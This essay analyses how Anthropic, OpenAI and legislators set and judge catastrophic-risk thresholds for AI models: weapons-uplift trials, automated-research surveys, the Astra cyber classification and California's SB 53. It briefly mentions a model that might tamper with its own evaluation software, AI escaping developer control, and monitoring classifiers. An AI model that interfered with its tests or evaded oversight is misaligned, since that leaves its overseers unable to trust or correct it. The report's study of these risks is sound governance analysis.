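Both companies justify their thresholds with threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. OpenAI's framework states the risk linked to each threshold. For example, its High biological threshold is the point at which OpenAI would expect terrorist attacks with known agents to become significantly more likely and more frequent.

Threat modelling can change a threshold for reasons that outsiders can check. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring stricter safeguards for models that crossed its threshold for copying themselves and surviving on their own. It had concluded that the level it had chosen didn't need them, so crossing it would only prompt more testing. In 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. It was worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model, which it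 thought was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. A critic could dispute that reasoning by showing that theft was more likely than Anthropic thought. Outsiders have reason to check both changes because they relaxed requirements, though that doesn't make them wrong.

A threat model also gives a company good reason to test whether an AI can coach someone through laboratory work, rather than test its general knowledge of biology. But turning "significantly more likely" into a number requires an estimate of the risk and a decision about how much is too much. OpenAI's framework includes neither for biological attacks.

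For expert advice, OpenAI draws on academic researchers, independent specialists, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. It also borrows from competitors, acknowledging in its framework that Meta's safety framework partly informed the five criteria and that its practice of reporting on capabilities and safeguards parallels Anthropic's. Regulators in other industries similarly copied limits from one another. Borrowing saves work, but agreement between companies is weaker evidence for a threshold if one of them took it from another.

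Insiders make the final decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. Senior management can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI said this committee was part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm. It also said that the advisory group "may" review staff judgements about safeguards.

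Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026.

The same two executives decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do about it. The board and the trust usually learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if it depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' models. Outside experts must review the report if Anthropic's models have crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust can also ask for a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers, who can't have a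 financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the executives.

Expert reviewers can find a missing threat or a badly designed test. They can also say they would have chosen a stricter threshold, but their knowledge of biology or computer security does not qualify them to make that choice for others.

### Comparison with a baseline

Most of these thresholds compare a model with a baseline, and the companies have generally set that baseline at a past date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks which specialists a weapons team would have had to recruit if the best AI models available to it were those of 2023.

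A fixed baseline date prevents the gradual build-up of risk described above, because companies must judge every model on the whole difference since 2021 or 2023. The choice of year still matters. A company that uses a 2023 baseline accepts whatever help that year's models already gave, while OpenAI accepts less because its baseline is earlier.

Comparison with a baseline can show that AI has made something easier, and good experiments can show by how much, but this doesn't establish that the earlier level of danger was acceptable or that a small increase in a very large danger is acceptable. Baselines also become harder to use as they age, because evaluators can take recent AI tools away from a group of volunteers but can't easily take away what the volunteers have already learned from them.

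### What a company can achieve

Anthropic's policy began as an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky described. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, puts more weight on what Anthropic expects to be able to do. The company now keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that should be "ambitious, yet achievable", which it stresses are "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop a method for finding holes in its weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced that the company had achieved this on 6 October, almost three months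 early.

Goals like this are useful because the public can see if the company fails to meet them. But achieving one shows only that Anthropic did what it planned. Whether its models are then safe enough depends on how dangerous they are, which the company could only estimate when it set the goal in February.

Beside each threshold, the policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to more kinds of use, along with advice to policymakers on detecting such threats. Its recommendation to the industry is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get past its safeguards reliably or cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at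 about the fourth level of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

Feasibility has also affected how precise the thresholds are. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer between what evaluators tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because it couldn't yet predict how large a buffer it needed, and it admitted that its tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish a buffer. In 2026 it stopped listing specific safeguards for future models because such lists had proved too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe. This approach is more adaptable, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong.

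The cost of a safeguard can matter as much as its technical difficulty. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs. A company can use this figure to estimate what a safeguard would take from its other work. In the earlier calculation, that is part of C, the cost of a safeguard that proves needless, but it doesn't help estimate L, the loss if a dangerous model goes without one.

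### What rivals might do

Anthropic explains the two sets of safeguards as a response to a collective-action problem. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If Anthropic stopped to build better safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence other developers, which might make the world less safe. The company therefore promises only what it expects to do regardless of its rivals, and says it "cannot commit" to following the stricter recommendations alone. It adds that the situation it fears hasn't yet arisen.

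An invented example shows how much this argument assumes. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 percent. If one of them stops, the total falls to about 4 percent. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the average risk from the other four by more than a quarter, to above 1.25 percent. That could happen if the others relied on the first company's safety research or copied its safeguards, or if they took over its customers and grew faster. If the company that stopped had been the most dangerous of the five, the increase would have to be larger. Anthropic argues in its policy that stopping could make the world less safe, but it gives no estimate of this kind.

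The policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
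| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table includes no commitment to delay if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Under competitive pressure, that may be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which outsiders would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

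OpenAI has a competitor clause too. When it announced its framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can relax its requirements, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

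The main criticism of Anthropic's change is that it gave up the promise that mattered most. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, complains that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. They are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back, but they don't oblige it to do so again.

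In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post published the day version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky (2026) expected people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw important commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He is right that the old policy didn't make the promise to pause irrevocable. But this is a limited defence, because it also means the public had less protection before 2026 than many readers of the policy supposed.

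Amodei's account of how Anthropic influences the industry is hard to reconcile with the collective-action argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in it. If the pressure is as strong as he says, a unilateral promise to stop might also lead others to follow. He answers that the race works best if Anthropic is among the leaders, though he admits that being in front speeds up the whole field.

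Amodei also thinks a general pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. But he wants development to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which it may lengthen, and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A company can evidently restrain itself unilaterally, but Anthropic's 14-day wait is perhaps a quarter or less of what Amodei would like every company to accept.

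Arguments about rivals can help show whether holding back would reduce the total danger, but they can't make that danger acceptable, and Anthropic doesn't claim they can. It promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the public would be nearly as exposed without them because of other developers' models. It also thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, decide which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judge whether the arguments are good enough.

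### Benefits and who weighs them

Anthropic says it aims to make sure the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". In each risk report, the company must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. If it relies on a comparison with other developers, it must also describe the benefits of continuing to improve its models, including any for safety research.

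Publishing this reasoning is better than leaving it unstated, because readers can then question whether a claimed medical benefit is likely, or whether a less capable model would provide most of it. But weighing benefits against risks requires a common measure for things as different as a faster cure and a higher chance of an epidemic, and Anthropic's policy doesn't supply one. Even if the benefits were much larger than the risks, the people who bear the risks might not be the ones who benefit. The British nuclear rule, which requires operators to keep reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, at least favors safety in close cases.

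A company also has a financial stake in how its models' benefits are judged. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its investors expect to profit from its models. Its executives might still weigh the benefits fairly, but outsiders have little way to tell whether their estimate is too generous.

### Where the public comes in

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework cites a survey, a citizens' panel or any other evidence of how much risk the public would accept. OpenAI lists only experts, industry bodies and governments among those it consults. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes independent testing and work with other third parties. These can improve an assessment, but they don't replace asking people how much risk they would accept.

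The public appears in these documents mainly as an audience. OpenAI says it shares what it learns so that society can make "well-informed choices". Anthropic wants the public to take its external reviewers' judgements seriously. If it goes ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, and defends this partly by comparing itself with rivals, it promises to describe what it has done to raise public awareness. This information could help people form a view, but neither company says how the public's view would change a threshold.

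Outsiders have had some influence on the wording. Anthropic clarified its threshold in April 2026 because readers had noticed that doubling the rate of progress could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Those readers improved the policy, but they were presumably people who study safety frameworks closely, and they pointed out an ambiguity in a threshold the company had already chosen.

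In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test advanced models for cyber, biological and other dangers before release, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. He also called for deliberation across society, but on new economic models and human purpose in a world without scarcity, which he said technologists couldn't settle alone.

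## How companies decide that a threshold has been reached

However a company words a threshold, someone has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Four such decisions show how companies do this. Anthropic made three between May 2025 and June 2026, two about weapons and one about automated research, and OpenAI made the other, about cyberattacks, in the summer of 2026. Both companies had test results, but people had to interpret them.

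Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test has a bar that any dangerous model should clear, so a model that falls short is probably safe. A rule-in test has a higher bar that only a dangerous model should clear, and it usually requires an expensive trial with human volunteers. Most of the difficulty has come from models that clear the lower bar but not the higher one.

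### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. For its main trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group averaged 63 percent, which Anthropic reported as a 2.53-fold improvement.

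According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an improvement of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable, and one of fivefold or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8-fold, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have counted as a 2.9-fold improvement. The Opus 4 group could not have reached a fivefold improvement, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's average.

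The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Designs worked or evaded screening, but never both |

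Opus 4 did slightly worse than earlier models on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human marking of that test unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon. But everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical error.

Even consistent results would have left doubt, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Anthropic admitted that it wasn't sure how improvements in written plans translate into the real world. Most of the experts it surveyed thought hands-on laboratory skill was important, but some thought others overrated it as a barrier. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published a few weeks after the decision, Ho and Berg (2025) raised the same problem about AI companies' biological tests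 in general.

Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Opus 4 without deciding whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did so because it wanted the protections ready before a model required them and expected to improve them through use. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that company policy called for the stronger safeguards whenever Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. Under that version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

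The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to need only moderate extra computing power and to interrupt few legitimate users. When a safeguard imposes little burden, people who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree to use it. They would find that harder if the only adequate safeguard were to withhold the model. The decision left open whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said it might remove the protections if more testing showed that it had not.

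### The zone of ambiguity and a trial with novices

More testing didn't give Anthropic a clear answer about its later models either. In February 2026 it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, and reported that the results "remain ambiguous".

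A trial by Hong and colleagues shows how a large experiment can fail to settle whether a threshold has been reached. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Because volunteers did the physical work, the trial is much closer than a planning exercise to the experiment Karnofsky considered ideal.

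The result is mildly reassuring, since AI didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. But if the two groups were about the same size, only four people succeeded with AI and five without it. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would probably have missed it. The researchers would have needed more than 600 participants to have a four in five chance of detecting a doubling.

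The trial also used models from mid-2025. Anthropic says laboratory studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive. A larger trial would give a more precise answer, but it would probably take longer, and fewer people would still be using the model it tested. It also wouldn't show how much a model helps trained biologists, who already have many of the skills the novices lacked.

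### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Later that month it replaced this threshold with one for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (2026) explains that the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached a threshold. On one test, it made a program run 427 times faster with the help of experimental supporting software. The bar was 300 times, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of an expert's work. But on a set of ordinary programming problems that Anthropic used to test for a less advanced level, the model solved an average of 21.24 out of 45, just short of the 22.5 required.

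The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given up to three months of improvements to its supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and gave a final result of none out of 16.

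Employees estimated that the model made them 30 to 700 percent more productive, with a median of 100 percent. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, because with some guidance it could sometimes finish a week's work in less than a day. But it lacked taste, had trouble revising its plans and lost track of context in large codebases. Anthropic had not set a cutoff score in advance, though it said that a model over the threshold should get many positive answers across most fields.

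At Anthropic, a specialist team summarised the evidence on Opus 4.6, another internal team criticised the summary, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ruled that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the case a "gray zone" and conceded that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested it. Anthropic found no sign that the model had interfered, but recognised that a less trustworthy model might.

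In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the research organisation METR accepted the conclusion, but not the argument, of a company report that relied on the same survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent. If all 16 had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic would still have reported none out of 16.

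METR also found that the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. Employees read in its title and opening line that it would help decide the model's safety level, and the crucial question came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and one of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but thought employees might find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation.

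METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It based its agreement that the risk was very low on its own tests and on months of public use, which had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would also have liked Anthropic to consider partial automation, because research might still speed up enormously if models ran every experiment while people chose the direction. The review wasn't completely independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but the company removed nothing from it.

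In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reached a similar verdict on the process. He agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's way of deciding was breaking down and might give the wrong answer for a later model.

The ruling had little practical effect. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed its third level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It prepared such a report anyway, so it wouldn't have to rely on the disputed judgement. As with Opus 4, the company could act without settling the question because the extra precaution was manageable.

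### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could help skilled teams develop new chemical or biological weapons. It began adjusting how it tested for this before it changed the threshold. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders checked 18 points for critical errors. Anthropic had originally treated an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, reasoning that even a few errors would stop anyone trying to follow the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic reported 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6, so the model would have passed under either figure. A model that averaged three errors would have set off the old warning but not the new one.

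Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold on 26 May 2026. Under the earlier wording, quoted in the notes *CB Threat Models*, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and use weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the rare specialists such a team would need. Anthropic says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reports that Anthropic considers the change a clarification, not a substantive one.

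About two weeks later, Anthropic judged that its new model Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold. In the model's system card, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", that is, make them significantly more capable.

It is debatable whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier threshold. Anthropic's description of what the model could do for well-resourced attackers sounds much like the old wording, which covered significant help to teams with moderate resources. But the old wording also required weapons far worse than Covid-19, and Anthropic doesn't say that Mythos 5 could help to make those. Version 3.4 of the policy refers instead to a weapon as harmful as the pandemic. The threshold therefore now covers smaller catastrophes but allows a model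 to give more help. Two evaluators could accept every test result for Mythos 5 and still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold, because they were using different versions of the policy.

Anthropic's reason for the revision is plausible. If a team's main obstacle is finding one of a few hundred specialists, a model that only speeds up its reading may not bring it much closer to a weapon. Someone who thinks several smaller kinds of help could add up to the same danger would prefer the earlier wording. Evidence about how past weapons programmes failed could inform that dispute, but Anthropic has said it has limited information about the attackers, partly because access to it is restricted.

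Some outsiders have criticised how Anthropic tests for the threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* argues that gaps in measurement bias a company towards finding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, because strong evidence of danger is harder to produce than doubt, and suggests intermediate warning levels. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a summary on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki, mentions an exercise in which general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists. The result seems directly relevant to whether a model can replace specialists, but this was a tabletop exercise and didn't test whether either group could do the laboratory work.

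In September Anthropic made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks for new tests developed with outsiders, larger trials with people, and independent risk assessments. According to MCNAIR, the newest automated test for this threshold dated from May. The models had improved since then, so these requests seem fair whether or not the judgement was right.

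Anthropic applied safeguards regardless of the ruling on whether the threshold had been reached. It launched Fable 5, the general-use model released alongside Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This precaution had greater drawbacks than the one for Opus 4, because it also turned away students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Whether the extra safety justified those drawbacks depended partly on how likely misuse was and partly on how much weight to give the people who lost access.

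### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about cyberattacks, announcing on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level. A model is at that level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

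OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases the conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The announcement doesn't include scores or name the people who decided, though OpenAI's framework leaves such decisions to senior management.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted before it was sure that a threshold had been reached. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for risky actions during training and testing. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

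On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified the model as its first at the Critical level. The change took 25 days, whereas Anthropic has been uncertain about biological weapons for more than a year. This may be partly because cyber ability is easier to test. Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a copy of a real system, but they can't ask volunteers to release a pathogen. For cyber tests, evaluators still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended those systems must be.

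Whether a model reached a threshold also depended on which company was judging it. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all Anthropic's cyber tests, and Anthropic reported abilities that it hadn't expected so soon. But Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations two days after classifying it as Critical. It restricted Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. People who accept that Astra was at the Critical level can still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released it, even with those restrictions.

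### Why the thresholds did little to create agreement

Anthropic planned to apply safeguards when a model reached one of its thresholds, and hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to do the same. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened, "although there was some of this effect". It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, and a company has a weak case for asking others to act when it isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous.

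The thresholds helped spread the idea of a safety framework. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and thinks these policies also informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies could therefore agree on the form of an if-then commitment without agreeing that any model had met the condition. Karnofsky's hope that people with different forecasts could accept the same commitment depends on whether they can recognise the capability when it arrives.

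Anthropic gave this account while explaining why it was dropping some of its promises, so it had reason to stress the faults of the old policy. METR's review supports the main point, since METR is a well-informed outsider and also found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic also blamed an American political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety rules, and a clearer test result might not have changed that. Anthropic's report came six months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, so it can't show how governments respond when a company says plainly that a model has crossed a threshold.

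### What better tests could settle

Better tests could settle several of these disputes. A larger laboratory trial could show whether AI doubles a novice's chance of success or makes no difference. Anthropic could give a model several months of an entry-level researcher's real assignments, instead of asking 16 employees to predict how it would perform. If the company still used a survey, it could ask employees for exact probabilities, as METR recommended. The results might come too late to inform the decision about that model, but they would show whether the company's earlier judgements had been too optimistic.

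Some disagreements are about what words mean. Several employees in the Opus 4.6 survey had been judging an easier threshold than the one Anthropic meant. A precise description of the job, with examples of work that counts, would probably have prevented the confusion. Evaluators and the people who rely on their reports can settle such disagreements by agreeing on the description, without a public debate.

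Anthropic set its bar for acceptable risk at a 2.8-fold improvement, a choice that no test could have determined. If a group's chance of making a weapon is 0.1 percent, a 2.8-fold increase adds 0.18 percentage points. If the chance is 5 percent, the same increase adds 9 percentage points. Better evidence could show which starting point is realistic and how many groups are likely to try, but somebody would still have to decide how many additional attacks to risk in exchange for the model's benefits.

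Test results also could not determine how long a company may continue while it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly dealt with uncertainty by adding safeguards that still let them release their models. This works while the safeguards are affordable and people believe they are effective. If a company could not tell whether a future model had reached a threshold, and withholding the model were the only adequate safeguard, the company would have to choose between losing the model's benefits and exposing the public to a possible danger.

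## How laws and governments set thresholds

When a company can't tell whether its model is dangerous, its own executives decide how much danger other people will face in the meantime. A government could take over that decision or limit it. California, New York, the European Union and the US federal government now have rules that depend on a threshold, and Anthropic has drafted a bill that would add another. Some of these thresholds were developed through open hearings, and one is secret. They differ in how much they let companies decide.

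### California's fifty people and one billion dollars

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

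The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk.

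SB 53 makes only two of the six choices described earlier for a biological weapons threshold: which harms count and how severe they must be. It describes likelihood with the words "foreseeable and material". Companies still choose the capability, the test and how much doubt to tolerate. At a hearing in July 2025, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, presented this as an improvement on an earlier bill. She said that AI companies would define their own safety protocols, make them public and then have to follow them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

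### Where the figures came from

The figures changed several times. Senator Scott Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to $500 million in damage and to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, shows that by then the new bill set the limits at more than 100 people or $1 billion. An amendment of 5 September lowered the number of people from 100 to 50.

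San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* gives the fullest account of why. In a committee hearing, Bauer-Kahan told Wiener that every life was sacred and asked him where he got a hundred, which seemed to her "like a lot". Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later said, "We had to pick a number." He said the September amendments followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the newspaper asked who had made each change and why, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

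The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53*, gives reasons for the kinds of harm in the definition but none for the numbers. The experts Newsom commissioned after his veto had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, measured against older technology such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that each listed harm would once have required an expert's knowledge. This argument explains why the definition includes weapons and cyberattacks, but it would equally support a limit of 10 deaths or 10,000.

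Nobody asked about the new figure when the committee met again on 11 September, according to CalMatters. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1, and the full Assembly passed it 57 to 7 the next day.

The definition's casualty and damage thresholds don't seem to have been worked out together. In July, they were 100 people or $1 billion, which equated one casualty with $10 million of damage. By September, legislators had halved the number of people but left the dollar amount unchanged, which raised the value of a casualty to $20 million. They may have had a reason for doubling it, but none appears in the analyses or the hearings.

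The lower limit broadened the definition, but other changes narrowed it and probably mattered more. In July the definition covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. By September the model had to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to write software that shut down hospitals and 500 people died, the July wording would have covered it, but the final wording probably wouldn't. The July version also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final version counts only a single incident. Ten linked attacks that each killed 20 people would have qualified under the old limit of 100, but don't under the new limit of 50.

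The definition lets a developer exclude the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that chatbots run on. A company therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. The rationale for this restriction is clear, since it prevents the gradual build-up of risk that a moving baseline allows.

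### What the hearings added

The public process let opponents of the bill be heard. Business groups got some of the narrower definitions and lower penalties they asked for. Legislators voted on the record, and voters can replace them. The threshold of 50 is public, so anyone who disagrees with it knows whom to ask for a change. The public has no such knowledge or influence when a company's executives choose a number in private.

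But the process was hurried. Jacqui Irwin, a member of the committee, complained in July that the committee had been given about a week to review the material. Legislators also made the most important changes outside the hearings, where nobody had to explain them. Wiener pointed to polls in which almost 80 percent of Californians supported his previous bill, but people can support a safety law without having a view on whether a catastrophe should mean 50 casualties or 100.

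The process therefore gave the number authority but no justification. The NRC, by contrast, derived its safety goals from risks that Americans already faced. The choice between 50 and 100 matters only for smaller disasters, because a model that could help start a pandemic exceeds either limit. A badly chosen number also does limited harm because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Its fines, of up to $1 million, are for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow a framework, and Wiener stressed that the bill created no new liability for the harm itself. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 a life, which divides the maximum fine by 50 deaths, is therefore not a penalty for the deaths.

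A legislature that has to set a numerical threshold could also plan to reconsider it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. California's July version used almost the same figures, which suggests that the two states drew on each other or on the same advisers. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the two legislatures independently reached the same view of what is catastrophic.

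The New York bill attached stricter duties to its figures than California's law does. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas California asks companies only to describe and follow their own rules. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines could have reached $30 million for repeat offences. The bill would also have required reports of events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as the theft of a model's weights, which California requires companies to report only if somebody is hurt.

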